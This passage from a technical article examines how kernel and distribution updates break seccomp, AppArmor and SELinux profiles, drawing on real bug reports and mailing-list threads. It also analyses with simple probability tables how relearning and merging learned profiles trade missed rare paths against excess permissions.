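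Birger's test program used its own filter instead of Docker's list. The filter allowed only `write`, `exit_group` and `fstat`, and killed the process if it made any other system call. A learned filter can be almost as strict. Tracing the program more thoroughly would not have helped, because `uretprobe` occurs only while someone has a tracing tool attached.

Birger asked the kernel developers to let `uretprobe` through regardless of the filter. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, refused at first. He called it a Docker issue, since seccomp exists to keep such policy outside the kernel and Docker's profile could be changed by editing a text file. He added that someone might want to block the call. Birger answered that only the kernel had changed, not the tracing tool, the traced program or Docker. Editing the profile would also require a version of libseccomp that supported the new call. Seccomp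 also has a strict mode that allows four fixed calls, so programs using it have no list to edit.

Cook came to favour withdrawing the new system call, but other developers resisted. Steven Rostedt asked whether the kernel could instead go back to breakpoints for any process with a filter. Oleg Nesterov pointed out that a function might install a filter after the kernel had already set up the probe. Cook eventually agreed to exempt the call because filters had never been able to block uretprobes when they used breakpoints, so the exemption took no control away from anyone, but he still considered the problem Docker's.

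When Cook accepted Birger's *[PATCH v3 1/2] seccomp*, he shortened the code and added the comment "Our single exception to filtering." Torvalds merged it during the development of Linux 6.14. In August 2025, a kernel development branch gained a second exception, for the related call `uprobe` (Olsa (2025), in *[tip: perf/core] seccomp*).

### Denylists let new calls through

`fchmodat2`, a recent system call that changes a file's permissions, caused problems under both kinds of list. In 2024 it broke containers under Docker's allowlist. According to Ubuntu's *Activity log for bug #2059734*, the call failed with EPERM when images with the glibc from Ubuntu 24.04 ran on older hosts, for instance in 32-bit ARM containers on 64-bit machines with Ubuntu 22.04. Adding an ENOSYS entry for the call, as Docker had done for `clone3`, did not work there because the hosts' libseccomp did not support `fchmodat2`.

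Nix, a package manager that builds software in a sandbox, had the opposite problem. Its filter was supposed to stop builds from creating setuid and setgid files, which run with the rights of the file's owner or group instead of those of the person who starts them. The filter was a hand-written denylist that refused the known ways of setting the setuid and setgid bits and allowed all other calls. Once the kernel supported `fchmodat2`, a build could use it to set the same bits, and the filter would allow it.

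No build fails when this happens, so nobody gets an error message to investigate. Adding a call to a denylist can also be hard when the C library used for the build doesn't support it yet, as alois31 (2024), a contributor to the Nix fork Lix, noted. On openSUSE, mrueckert had to ask for a newer libseccomp while trying to build Nix (*libseccomp is missing __SNR_fchmodat2*).

alois31 wrote an allowlist to replace the denylist, with several hundred permitted calls and ENOSYS as the default. If the developers forget to update it, very recent programs will fail as they would on a slightly older kernel, and a new way of setting the forbidden bits will not slip through. The larger filter takes more work to evaluate, but alois31 had seen no convincing evidence that this slowed programs down in practice.

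ENOSYS was a more practical default for this filter than for Docker's. This filter is built into a single program, so users had no existing profiles that assumed EPERM. It also allows almost every call that glibc 2.38 supports, so the calls it leaves out are mostly new, apart from a few that alois31 considered dangerous.

A separate commit blocks `io_uring` on the grounds that it may become dangerous. Programs use `io_uring` to queue many kinds of file and network operations, and kernel developers can add more kinds without adding a system call. A filter that checks call numbers cannot distinguish the new operations from the old ones, whether it uses an allowlist or a denylist.

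QEMU, which runs virtual machines, switched from an allowlist to a small denylist in 2017 (Otubo (2017), in *seccomp*). In the runc discussion, justincormack also favoured listing only the calls to block, even though new calls would get through. Other participants wanted runc to keep blocking unknown calls and change only the error it returned. A learned profile is built from a recording of what a program does. The recording doesn't show which other calls are dangerous, so it can produce an allowlist but not a denylist.

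### What would a profile have to record?

To return the right error, a filter needs to reflect which system calls existed when its author wrote the profile. Checking which calls the running kernel supports does not help. If the kernel gains 50 calls next week, the kernel and libseccomp will support them, but a profile written before then will not include them.

The person who opened the runc discussion wanted container definitions to state the highest system call number known at the time. The filter would return ENOSYS for any call above that number, and maintainers would raise the number only after updating the policy. Under this rule, allowing `close_range` would not have changed the error for `clone3` unless someone also raised the maximum. The filter would still have returned the wrong error for `uretprobe`, whose number is lower than those of calls added years earlier.

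Recording a kernel version would handle `uretprobe`, provided some library tracks when each call first appeared. Sarai planned to move runc to this approach eventually. A profile could also list every call its author considered, including rejected ones. Such a list is long, but it does not depend on numbering or on knowing when each call appeared.

alois31's source code contains a list of this kind. Each call in libseccomp's table should appear either as an allow rule or in a comment marking it as skipped, often with a reason. The comment for `fchmodat2`, for example, notes that it is dangerous and requires glibc 2.39. A script compares the list with libseccomp's table and prints the differences, so maintainers can see which new calls they still have to decide about.

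Docker describes containers to runc in a standard format, the runtime specification. In January 2021, that format had no field for the default error, a kernel version or deliberately excluded calls, so Docker could not pass this information to runc. libseccomp then had no record of which kernel version had introduced a call, and its rules could not test whether one call number was higher than another.

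By July 2021 the specification had a field called `defaultErrnoRet`, which sets a single default error, and someone had submitted a patch to make Docker's profile use ENOSYS. In October, FreeIPA, an identity-management system, adopted a profile from Podman's developers with ENOSYS as the default. The field does not distinguish new calls from rejected ones, so anyone who chooses ENOSYS must add explicit EPERM rules for the calls that need them.

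The kernel-version approach was still a plan in July 2021. Sarai thought the logic belonged in libseccomp, which did not yet provide the version information. In January 2025 he still described runc's handling of new calls as "a bunch of ugly logic" for cases where Docker had not updated its profile.

A tool that learns profiles could save the kernel version and the list of known calls with each recording, with almost no overhead. But there is little reason to return EPERM for any call missing from a purely learned list, because nobody reviewed and rejected those calls. If the default is ENOSYS, an updated program can often fall back to the older call, which the recording probably captured. Returning ENOSYS does not help when a change has no fallback, such as glibc's switch from `open` to `openat`, and some fallbacks, such as the one for `getrandom`, are less secure.

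## How do distribution updates break AppArmor and SELinux policies?

glibc's switch from `open` to `openat` gave AppArmor and SELinux policies no reason to fail, because both check which file a program opens and not which system call it uses. They depend on other things that a distribution can change: the files a program touches, the rules the distribution ships, the labels on files and processes, and the tools that compile and load the rules. Unless stated otherwise, the policies in this section are curated.

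### The program needs something new

In July 2025, a Fedora 42 user began getting an SELinux alert at every boot. Thomson (2025), in *SELinux is preventing /usr/lib/systemd/systemd-oomd from 'watch' accesses*, reported that the alerts started with the latest update. The machine had systemd 257.7 and version 42.2 of Fedora's SELinux policy package. systemd-oomd, a service that kills processes when memory runs short, was trying to monitor changes to the socket that programs use to reach D-Bus, a message service. This requires SELinux's `watch` permission, which the policy did not grant to systemd-oomd for that socket.

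Nothing broke, because the system call succeeded even though the machine was enforcing its policy. The log entry is marked `permissive=1`. SELinux can put a single type into permissive mode, the equivalent of AppArmor's complain mode, and Fedora had apparently done so for systemd-oomd. Four other reports were duplicates of Thomson's. Policy version 42.3 stopped the alerts and reached all Fedora 42 users within a week.

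systemd-homed, which manages users' home directories, was less lucky. In October 2024, testers on Fedora's update site found that the service would not start on Fedora 41 with policy version 41.21. systemd 256.7 had tried to create the directory `/var/cache/systemd/home` for it. SELinux denied `add_name`, the permission to add an entry to a directory, and systemd gave up with "Permission denied". Zdenek Pytela, who maintains Fedora's policy, concluded that systemd needs to create this directory on at least some installations and changed the policy to allow it. With a test build of the new policy, systemd created the directory with its own label, `systemd_homed_cache_t`, and the service started. Version 41.23 replaced the faulty build.

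It's debatable whether the program or the policy caused this failure. The missing permission was for something systemd does, but the testers called the failure a regression in the policy build, and Fedora's CoreOS test also failed with that build. Pytela noted that the result also depended on the order in which people installed their updates, and that they might have to delete the directory to reproduce the fault. Systemd doesn't have to create the directory if it already exists, so a policy learned on such a machine would lack the permission from the start. The problem would appear only on a fresh installation or after someone cleared the cache.

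### The policy gets stricter

Flatpak distributes desktop programs and runs them in a sandbox built by a tool called bwrap. In July 2024, Ubuntu 24.04 users found that some of these programs could no longer save files. In *Apparmor*, klo traced this to an update of the AppArmor package from 4.0.0-beta3 to 4.0.1, which installed a new profile for bwrap. The programs themselves had not changed. KeePassXC, a password manager, could not write its settings, and other users reported trouble with Steam, Telegram and Nextcloud.

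AppArmor had denied the operation `link`. Gabriel de Perthuis traced the sequence in Steam:

1. The program creates a temporary file that has no name yet.
2. It writes the data to the file.
3. It links the finished file to its final name, so that nobody ever sees a half-written version.
4. The link fails with the error "No such file or directory".

Adding the missing rule might not have been enough. John Johansen, an AppArmor developer, explained that two profiles applied to the program at once, one for bwrap and one for whatever runs inside it. AppArmor also treated the nameless file as a deleted one. Johansen thought, at first glance, that the rules should have allowed one of the two kinds of link request in the log. A user who turned the log entries into rules could therefore have lengthened the profile and still been unable to save.

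Robie Basak, an Ubuntu developer, reversed the whole update. Package managers normally install only higher version numbers, so he gave the old code the version number 4.0.1really4.0.0-beta3. Downgrading by hand had not fixed the problem, because the package manager left the new profile in the configuration directory, where AppArmor kept loading it. Basak's package deleted the file but did not unload the profile from running systems, so users still had to reboot. Unloading it would have left bwrap unconfined, and Basak couldn't rule out that some users had installed the profile for their own reasons. Ubuntu waived its usual seven-day test period. For the next release, the developers moved the profile into a separate package of additional profiles.

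A profile learned for KeePassXC would have included the link operation, but AppArmor would still have blocked it. When AppArmor applies several profiles to one program, each of them has to allow the request.

A year later, Ubuntu's daily tests caught a similar case before release. Launchpad's *DENIED messages attributable to systemd-detect-virt profile appearing in AppArmor logs* concerns a new profile for `systemd-detect-virt` in an early version of AppArmor 5.0. The program checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, and the profile blocked it from sending messages to systemd's log and notification sockets. The denials first appeared in the first system image with the new AppArmor version.

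The most recent case is also the least certain. *SELinux regression in selinux-policy-42.1.7-1.el10_1.1* (Chromy, 2026) reported on 5 March 2026 that updating Rocky Linux 10.1's policy from 42.1.7-1.el10 to 42.1.7-1.el10_1.1 had made systemd malfunction. SELinux denied systemd `mac_admin`, a privilege for administering security labels. Managing services failed, both by hand and through the automation tool Ansible, and reverting to the old policy fixed the problem immediately. As of April 2026, nobody had confirmed the report, which still had the status "new" and no replies. It shows what happened in one organisation's environment and may not reflect a general fault in Rocky's policy.

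### A label changes

An AppArmor signal rule that names the other process's label stops matching if that label changes. *AppArmor blocks sending signals on Ubuntu 25.04 host*, a forum post about the container manager Incus, gives an example. The poster ran `apt update` in an Ubuntu 24.04 container on an Ubuntu 25.04 host, and the command froze. A tool that `apt` runs had started a helper process and then tried to stop it with a signal. AppArmor denied the signal, so the tool waited forever for the helper to exit.

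The container's profile allowed signals to any process with the same profile name, `incus-noble-lxc_</var/lib/incus>`. On a 24.04 host, the helper's label in the log was identical to that name. On 25.04 it had become `incus-noble-lxc_</var/lib/incus>//&unconfined`. `//&` means that two profiles apply together, and `unconfined` allows everything, so both labels should confine the helper in the same way. But AppArmor seems to have compared the labels as text, which no longer matched.

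The author did not find out why Ubuntu had changed the label. He added a rule allowing signals to the longer label, and another user with the same hang found that it worked. Both hoped that Incus would add the rule to its template for generating profiles. A signal rule learned on 24.04 would have needed the same addition if it named the label in the log.

Labels matter more in SELinux, where every decision depends on them. In January 2025, nightly tests of Cockpit, a web interface for administering Linux machines, began to fail with version 41.29 of Fedora's SELinux policy because a virtual machine could not connect to `nbdkit`, a program that supplies it with a disk image. In *41.29-1.fc41 regression*, Pitt (2025) reported that the test passed when he updated the policy alone, and still passed when he then updated FreeIPA's policy package. It failed only when he updated both together.

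Pitt compared the two states and found that the label of the `nbdkit` program file had changed after the joint update from `bin_t`, the general label for programs, to `nbdkit_exec_t`. SELinux therefore ran `nbdkit` under its own type, `nbdkit_t`, and no rule let the virtual machine connect to a process of that type. When Pitt restored the old label, the test passed.

He thought the new label looked correct. Under the old label, a missing rule had gone unnoticed, and Pytela added it in version 41.31. A module learned on this machine before the update would have contained rules for `nbdkit`'s old type. Those rules would have been useless after the update, even though `nbdkit` still did the same work.

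### The rules fail to load

Fedora's SELinux policy consists of modules. The distribution supplies a base set, packages such as Cockpit add their own, and an administrator can install more. `semodule` compiles them into the single binary policy that the kernel loads. If two modules give conflicting labels for the same files, the compilation fails.

In January 2022, Marušák could no longer restart Cockpit on Fedora 35 after updating the SELinux policy from 35.7 to 35.10 (*New selinux-policy release breaks Cockpit*, 2022). SELinux had stopped systemd from deleting two links that Cockpit had left in its runtime directory, because the rule granting the `unlink` permission was in Cockpit's own module, which was no longer active.

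zpytela (2022), in *selinux-policy-35.10-1.fc35*, as Pytela's account on the update site is called, explained that version 35.10 contained a rule that duplicated one in Cockpit's module. After the update, none of the custom modules were active on machines with that module, whichever programs they belonged to. Users could not start containers with Podman or update Flatpak. One could not log in to a graphical session. Another told SELinux to relabel the whole disk, which locked him out of his machine until he repaired it from an installation image.

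One user had a hand-written module for his mail filters that had not changed in years, but `semodule` now failed to install it. He wasn't using Cockpit and had its package only because it comes with Fedora Server. A learned module would have had the same trouble, because `semodule` compiles it together with the rest of the policy. An administrator could not add a learned rule to allow the denied operation either, since that also requires a successful compilation. Going back to version 35.9 worked.

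Pytela submitted a repaired version the day Marušák reported the problem, and it reached all users a day later. zpytela (2022) warned that installing it would print the same error one last time, but that the inactive modules would then be active again. The faulty version had spread quickly because Fedora releases an update automatically once enough testers approve it. Pytela usually asks for five approvals, but this time he had forgotten to raise the default of three. The Cockpit developers complained that ten hours had not been enough to run their tests.

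Three years later, testers of version 41.29 reported a very similar problem on Fedora's update site. The types for Podman, Flatpak and several other packages became invalid during the update, and became valid again when a tester went back to 41.28. Pytela agreed that this looked like disabled modules, but he could not reproduce it and found no related change in the new version. Pitt's failing test came from the same update, but the label on `nbdkit` explained that failure, so it doesn't explain why the other types disappeared.

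The forum post *Semodule -B conflicting filecon rules* may contain part of the answer. A Fedora 41 user could not rebuild the policy because a module called `extra_binsbin` conflicted with two base modules, and solved the problem by reinstalling the policy packages. An installation script generates `extra_binsbin` as a temporary workaround for packages whose rules still use old paths. Pitt's machine had the same module before the update, with entries for programs that appear to belong to those two base modules. If the base policy later gained such entries and the script did not regenerate the module, the result would be the same kind of conflict as in 2022. Nobody has shown that the other reports had this cause.

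The unconfirmed failure on Rocky Linux could belong here too. The kernel checks `mac_admin` when a process tries to set a label that the loaded policy doesn't define, and Fedora users saw `mac_admin` denials in 2022 while their modules were inactive. Chromy's systemd may therefore have been handling labels from a module that failed to load. He did not list his modules, so this is a guess.

AppArmor doesn't compile its profiles into one policy, so a faulty profile can't disable the others in this way. But it caches each compiled profile, and the cached copy can be out of date. In 2015, Ubuntu Core 15.04 machines kept enforcing old rules after upgrading to a newer system image. According to Launchpad's *apparmor cache not updated when apparmor.d rules change*, the tool that loads profiles had compared each profile's modification time with that of its cached copy. A profile in a new image is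 dated to when the image was built, which can be earlier than when the machine created its cache. In that case, the tool treats the outdated copy as current.

The symptom was a denied `mkdir`, although the profile on disk was correct. The developers considered storing the profile's modification time in the cache, but settled on deleting the cache at each upgrade, which adds a couple of seconds to the next start. A profile relearned on the machine would not have this problem because it gets a current timestamp, but one copied from elsewhere with its old timestamp could.

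### Declaring what a profile was written for

A kernel update can also break a profile by checking something the kernel previously ignored. For example, older kernels let confined programs exchange data through message queues without an AppArmor check. If a newer kernel adds that check, a default-deny profile created before the change has no rule for message queues, and an unchanged program loses access to them.

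AppArmor 2 compiled all profiles for the same set of kernel features, which was either a fixed set chosen by the administrator or, by default, whatever the running kernel supported. According to AppArmor's documentation, this led to denials and failures when people booted new kernels. Since AppArmor 3, each profile can declare its own feature set. For example, the line `abi <abi/2.13>,` means that the profile was written for the features of AppArmor 2.13, so the kernel does not apply newer kinds of checks to it.

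A test in Launchpad's *Policy needs improved feature versioning to ensure it is correctly being applied* compares two AppArmor profiles that differ only in their `abi` line. The test program passes with `abi <abi/2.13>,` but when the line is `abi <kernel>,` which selects every feature the running kernel supports, the program cannot open a message queue and reports "Permission denied".

Old profiles have no such line, so a distribution can set a default for them. According to AppArmor, a declaration in the profile overrides this default. Ubuntu used such a default when it added message queue rules to its 20.04 and 22.04 releases. Garcia, in *[SRU] apparmor*, explained that existing policies would continue to work because the default excluded the new check. But one customer, Honeywell, had profiles that contained message queue rules and no declaration, so the default would have switched those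 rules off. Ubuntu therefore made an exception so that AppArmor enforces message queue rules in profiles without a declaration.

However, new checks don't apply to a profile until someone updates the line (AppArmor, 2020). Until then, a confined program can use message queues as freely as before. Johansen changed older versions of AppArmor to ignore the line with a warning, but they still reject a profile that contains a kind of rule they don't support.

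The declaration suits learned profiles. A recording from an old kernel cannot contain message queue events, because that kernel never reported any. If the profile declares the feature set of the kernel used for the recording, a new kernel will not deny message queue operations just because the profile has no rules for them. But the declaration only covers kinds of operation. It can't help when a program starts to use a new file, and it would not have prevented the bwrap failure, which came from a new profile.

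When the kernel supports permissions that an SELinux policy doesn't define, one setting for the whole policy determines whether the kernel allows them, denies them or refuses to load the policy. The status report in the forum post about `extra_binsbin` shows that Fedora 41 allows them.

This protection ends once the policy defines the permission, and SELinux then denies it to every type that has no rule allowing it. For example, the policy defined the `watch` permission that systemd-oomd requested but did not grant it to that service. Administrators cannot exempt their own modules, because the setting applies to the base policy and all modules together.

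| | AppArmor | SELinux | Seccomp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of what the authors knew | A line in each profile, or a system-wide default | The permissions that the policy defines | None |
| Treatment of anything newer | The kernel does not check it | One setting for the whole policy: allow, deny or refuse to load | The same default action as for any other unlisted call |

A seccomp filter has nowhere to put such a record, which is why runc has to guess from the highest call number on the list. Even with one, seccomp could not simply copy AppArmor's answer. When the kernel starts to check message queues, programs could already use them, so skipping the check takes away no protection that existed before. A new system call may let a program do something it could not do before. Kees Cook made the same distinction when he agreed to exempt `uretprobe`: filters had never been able to block that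 kind of tracing. (SELinux's setting is less safe than this suggests if the new permission guards a kernel feature that is itself new.)

### Repair the profile or remove it?

A maintainer can usually get a program running again in minutes by removing its broken profile. In a stable release, however, removing the profile is itself a regression, because users expect updates to fix faults and change little else.

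Ubuntu 24.04 requires a program to have explicit permission before it can create a user namespace, an isolated environment that many sandboxes depend on. Some KDE packages had received AppArmor profiles before the release, but these did not work properly. For the following release, the packager was switching to profiles that grant the permission and otherwise leave the programs unconfined, and Ubuntu's developers had to decide whether to do the same in 24.04.

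Basak, in *[SRU] Fix hard coded path in apparmor profiles*, used the mathematics program Cantor as his example. Turning off Cantor's confinement in an update would make users less secure, contrary to what they expect of a stable release. But he didn't think it reasonable to demand that the packager rewrite every profile, and to leave the programs broken if the packager couldn't. He asked for suggestions and wondered whether someone could help repair the profiles.

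The objection to removing confinement seems weaker if the program doesn't start at all, because confinement is worth little to people who can't use it. The objection is stronger if only one function fails, because removing confinement then makes every user less secure to fix a function that many of them may never have used.

Basak had no such doubts about withdrawing the bwrap profile. The faulty update had introduced the confinement, so removing it returned users to what they had when they installed 24.04. Even so, he preferred making people reboot to unloading the profile on a running system.

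Users who can't wait for the maintainers work around the problem themselves, often by turning off protection for more than the affected program. klo disabled only the bwrap profile, but another user in the same discussion, whose text editor would not start, switched off the restriction on user namespaces for his entire machine. In *Dnf upgrade problem with selinux-policy-targeted-38.1.11-2.el9_2 on amavis-new*, an AlmaLinux administrator described a failed policy update that stopped his mail filter. He put SELinux into permissive mode, so it blocked nothing on his server while he waited for a corrected package. The next policy version failed with the same errors.

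Going back to the previous policy package keeps the confinement, and it worked in the Fedora and Rocky cases. But it isn't always possible. Systems that use ostree install each update as a complete image. Red Hat tells administrators of these systems to return to an earlier image if they need an older policy, which also undoes all other updates. For its own services, Fedora can also leave a type in permissive mode until the rules are good enough. This logs missing permissions for the maintainers, as with systemd-oomd, but provides no protection.

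### Learned rules on top of a curated policy

None of the policies in these cases was purely learned. On distributions that ship their own policy, administrators usually add learned rules to it. Fedora's alerts encourage this. Thomson's alert included one command that collects the denials for systemd-oomd and turns them into a policy module with `audit2allow`, and another that installs the module.

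Such a module depends on the underlying policy because its rules name types that the base policy or a package's module defines, and `semodule` has to compile them all together. During the Fedora failure of 2022, any learned modules would have become inactive along with the rest. Learning rules from the denials during that failure would also have been a mistake, because most of those rules would have manually granted access that the repaired policy restored a day later.

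On image-based systems, a local rule meant to fix a problem can keep the whole SELinux policy from being updated. Mosnacek (2022) described this fault in *deploy*, a change to ostree. When ostree updates a system, it keeps any configuration file that differs from the one in the old image, assuming the administrator edited it. Adding a single SELinux module changes the compiled policy, so ostree treats the whole policy as edited and doesn't update it. The programs are updated, but their rules stay at the old version. Changing one of the policy's built-in switches has the same effect.

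A learned rule can cause false denials in unrelated programs. Abbott (2023), in *Fix selinux-policy update behavior under rpm-ostree with user-installed policy modules*, reported that a customer who had changed the policy on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.0 had problems after upgrading to 9.1. Version 9.1 already included Mosnacek's change, which rebuilds the policy during the update. But the old system prepares the upgrade, so the fix had to be in 9.0, and Red Hat never added it there. Red Hat's CoreOS edition worked around the problem by rebuilding the policy at every boot. In *Installing SELinux Policies*, a Fedora forum discussion, one participant recommends returning to the unmodified base policy to avoid trouble with later updates.

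Learned additions can also allow too much. *SELinux is preventing udev-event from using the 'dac_override' capabilities* (Páral, September 2025) describes an alert that appeared on Fedora 43 whenever Páral started a virtual machine. Another user began to see it after upgrading from Fedora 42. `dac_override` lets a process ignore ordinary file permissions, including restrictions on writing. The alert mainly recommended looking for a file with wrong permissions, but it also included the usual commands for creating a local module.

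The log contained a second denial from the same moment, for `dac_read_search`, which only lets a process read files and search directories. When a process without the ordinary permissions tries to read a file, Linux checks for this narrower privilege first, and checks for `dac_override` only if SELinux refuses it. A module built from the log would have allowed both. Pytela wrote one that allowed only `dac_read_search`, and a user confirmed that it worked. The official fix came in policy version 42.25 in March 2026, almost six months after the first report. An administrator who had followed the alert's suggestion in the meantime would still have had the broader permission in place after installing the fix.

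## How is a broken profile relearned, and what does relearning leave behind?

Relearning a profile means recording the updated program and revising the profile from the new record. SUSE's *Managing profiled applications* tells administrators to update a program's AppArmor profile whenever they install a new version or a patch. The procedure is much the same for AppArmor and SELinux:

1. Look in the log for a denial from the time of the failure, to confirm that confinement caused it.
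2. Put that one program into complain or permissive mode.
3. Repeat the operation that failed, then use the program's other functions.
4. Collect the violations from the log.
5. Decide for each one whether the profile should allow it.
6. Load the revised profile.
7. Return the program to enforce mode and run it again.
8. Watch the log for further denials.

`aa-logprof` reads AppArmor's log and proposes new rules, and `audit2allow` does the same for SELinux. Both leave the decision in step 5 to the administrator.

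### Confirming the cause

Ubuntu tells people reporting bugs that AppArmor is not to blame if the log has no AppArmor entry from the time of the failure. But on machines without the logging service auditd, the kernel limits how fast it writes AppArmor entries, so the relevant one may be missing. Ubuntu suggests lifting the limit while debugging.

SELinux policies also contain `dontaudit` rules, which hide denials from the log because many programs request more access than they need. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains how to temporarily disable them. It adds that Linux checks ordinary file permissions before it consults SELinux. If those permissions deny access, SELinux logs nothing, and a new SELinux rule would not help.

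Seccomp gives even less information. Kubernetes' *Having fun with seccomp profiles on the edge* (2023) demonstrates this with a small Go program written only to call `uname`. When the author removed `uname` from the program's learned profile, the program crashed with the message "operation not permitted", which did not name the blocked call. When he changed the profile's default action from returning an error to logging, the program ran normally and the log named `uname`.

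### Deciding what to allow

A log entry shows what a program tried to do. According to SUSE, someone who knows the application has to judge whether that was normal, because a denial may be an attack that the profile stopped. That judgement is harder after an update, because nobody has much experience of how the new version normally behaves. If the update contains malicious code, the recording will include that code's requests too.

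Even a legitimate request may not call for a new rule. In one of Red Hat's examples, SELinux stops the Apache web server from reading a web page because the file has the label for Samba, a file-sharing service. `sealert`, a program that interprets denials, gives a confidence of 92.2 to restoring the file's proper label and only 1.41 to adding a new rule. Restoring the label corrects one file, whereas a rule would apply to every file with the Samba label. Red Hat therefore advises against using `audit2allow` as the first response to a denial. *audit2allow*, the tool's manual page (Srivastava and Walsh, 2010), similarly warns against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the tool recommends.

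The tools' defaults matter when an administrator has dozens of entries to review. According to AppArmor's *aa-logprof*, the default answer is "Allow" if the profile was in complain mode when the kernel logged the event, and "Deny" otherwise. Someone who records a program in complain mode and then accepts every default will therefore allow everything the program did.

Answering "Deny" adds an explicit rule that blocks the operation and keeps it out of the log. AppArmor's *aa-complain* notes that such rules apply even in complain mode. If a later version of the program needs the operation, it will fail in both enforce and complain modes without a log entry, and Ubuntu's test would wrongly suggest that AppArmor isn't the cause.

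### Why enforce mode reveals one denial at a time

A program that stops at its first denied operation never attempts the operations that would have followed. Dan Walsh, an SELinux developer at Red Hat, gave an example in reply to a question from Rule (2015). If a program is not allowed to read a directory or the files in it, SELinux in enforcing mode logs one denial, for the directory. In permissive mode, the program gets into the directory, and SELinux also logs denials for the files.

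Repairing a profile in enforcing mode can therefore take many rounds of adding a rule and running the program again. Casale (2015), in *Unexpected behavior in permissive mode*, compared this to "wack-a-mole". He was revising his organisation's own policies after the update to CentOS 7.1 and had hoped to see all the denials at once in permissive mode, but his log showed none. He learned only in enforcing mode that SELinux was stopping a process of the backup program Bacula from running a password-checking tool.

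One possible reason is that SELinux normally logs each kind of violation only once in permissive mode. *SELinux logging problem*, a mailing-list discussion, explains that after the first denial SELinux caches the permission and doesn't log later requests that match the cached entry. Rule found that even using different file names produced no new log messages if the process type, file type, object class and permission were the same.

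One entry is enough to write a rule, because an SELinux rule names those four things. But if the first violation happened before the administrator began recording, the program appears to need nothing new, and then fails once SELinux enforces the policy again. Reloading the policy clears the cache. So does switching to enforcing mode and back, which Miroslav Grepl of Red Hat suggested to Casale. Anyone learning SELinux rules should clear the cache before each recording.

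In complain mode, the program runs without most of its profile's protection. An attacker who takes it over during recording can do things the profile would normally block, and those actions may end up in the new profile. Red Hat recommends making only the affected type permissive, so the rest of the machine stays protected. Fedora's *New features in SELinux policy*, written for a policy update in 2021, instead told users with new denials to put the whole system into permissive mode until the next reboot.

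Kubernetes warns of the same risk when untrusted programs run under a seccomp filter that only logs. The logging also slows the machine considerably.

### How long must a recording run?

A recording has to include a path through the program before the profile can allow what happens on it. If the program takes that path with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a path taken in 1% of runs:

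| Recorded runs | Probability of missing the path |
|---|---|
| 14 | 87% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 600 | 0.2% |

Rarer paths require proportionally more runs. For a path taken in 0.1% of runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to reduce the probability of missing it to 5%. A program may also have many rare paths. If it has ten independent paths, each taken in 1% of runs, 300 recorded runs will miss at least one about 40% of the time.

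The practical meaning of these numbers depends on what counts as a run. If a run is one request to a busy web server, 300 runs may take less than a minute, and any missed path that occurs in 1% of runs will show up soon after the profile is enforced. If a run is one day of operation, a 1% path happens about every hundred days, as renewing a certificate might. A two-week recording will probably miss it, and the denial may come months after an update that seemed to go well.

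Repeating a test suite helps less than the formula suggests, because the runs are not independent. A suite that never fills the log file will not trigger the system calls that rotate it, even after 300 repetitions. To record that path, someone has to write a test for it or record the program in real use.

The tool may also limit what a recording can include. `aa-genprof` has to keep running throughout the test, and SUSE notes that the machine cannot reboot during that time. To record how a service behaves while the machine boots, the administrator therefore has to put the profiles into complain mode and read the log afterwards.

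The Security Profiles Operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, can gather more runs at once by recording several copies of a container. By default it makes a separate profile for each copy, but Red Hat's *Security Profiles Operator* describes an option to merge them. Three copies handling different requests will reach rare paths sooner than one. However, they all start in much the same way, so the extra copies add little information about start-up.

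### Merging keeps old permissions

After recording a new version's operations, an administrator can add the new ones to the old profile or replace the profile with one learned only from that recording. `aa-logprof` adds to the old profile, using violations it reads from the log. An operation that the program has stopped using causes no violation, so nothing in the log would prompt the tool to suggest removing the rule that allows it.

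Suppose a program needs 60 system calls and its learned profile allows exactly those. Five updates each replace three calls with three that are not yet on the list. If the administrator merges the new calls into the profile every time, the final profile allows 75 calls. The program still needs only 60, so 15, or a fifth of the list, are excess permissions. In general, k updates that each replace r calls leave k × r excess permissions, provided the program never returns to an old call.

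Learning the profile from scratch after each update would avoid all 15, but it would also discard what earlier recordings captured about rare paths. Suppose the same program has one more path, which is taken in 1% of runs and needs an additional system call that no update changes. The administrator records 100 independent runs of the original version and 100 after each update.

| After five updates | Merging | Learning afresh |
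|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | 15 | 0 |
| Recorded runs behind the current profile | 600 | 100 |
| Probability that the profile lacks the rare call | 0.2% | 37% |

Relearning a profile from scratch carries the same 37% risk of missing the rare call at every update. The chance that at least one of the five new profiles lacks the call is about 90%. Relearning would also drop any call that someone added by hand after a failure in production, unless the test suite now covers that failure.

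The relative importance of the two errors depends on the program. A call missing from the profile can stop a payment system, while an excess permission is harmless until an attacker finds a use for it. Most administrators have a stronger incentive to merge, because they hear only about false denials.

As a compromise for seccomp, the administrator can merge the lists and then change the entries missing from the newest recording from "allow" to "log". The kernel still lets those calls through, so nothing breaks, but it logs any use. The administrator can later remove entries that have gone unused for long enough. The coverage calculation applies here too, so 100 days without a log entry are weak evidence that a program no longer needs a call it used to make about once every hundred days.

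An AppArmor profile may get shorter while allowing many more files, so counting its rules is a poor way to check whether it has become more permissive. `aa-logprof` can replace the last parts of a path with wildcards, and it deletes any existing rules that the new rule covers. In the manual's example, three keystrokes widen a rule for one image file to everything under `/usr/share/themes/`.

A recording tool can also add permissions that the program never used. For the Go program that called `uname`, the tool `spoc` recorded 16 system calls, most of them made by Go's runtime code. It then added 68 more that runc and a similar program may need to start a container, bringing the profile to 84. Users can turn these additions off or choose their own, according to Kubernetes.

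Those 68 calls include `faccessat2` but not `clone3`. Under runc's rule, that combination can stop a program from creating threads after an update to glibc 2.34, even if the program itself never called `faccessat2`.

Temporary rules also accumulate. Fedora's 2021 instructions end with a step for removing the local SELinux module once the distribution has fixed its policy. The procedure includes no reminder to do this, and the machine works equally well if users forget.

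The Security Profiles Operator offers two ways to limit the growth. An administrator can bind a profile to a particular image version, such as nginx 1.21, and record a separate profile for the next version. Old permissions then disappear with the old image. But if someone deploys version 1.22 without a new binding, the old binding does not match. The old profile then causes no false denials, but the container runs with whatever profile the cluster applies by default, if any.

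The other way is to set a list of the only system calls that profiles may allow. The operator rejects any profile that allows a call outside the list, so a person has to decide on each addition to it. If an administrator shortens the list, the operator automatically removes installed profiles that no longer comply. Kubernetes will not create a container whose profile is missing from the node, so shortening the list could prevent a program from starting the next time it is launched.

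### When to relearn

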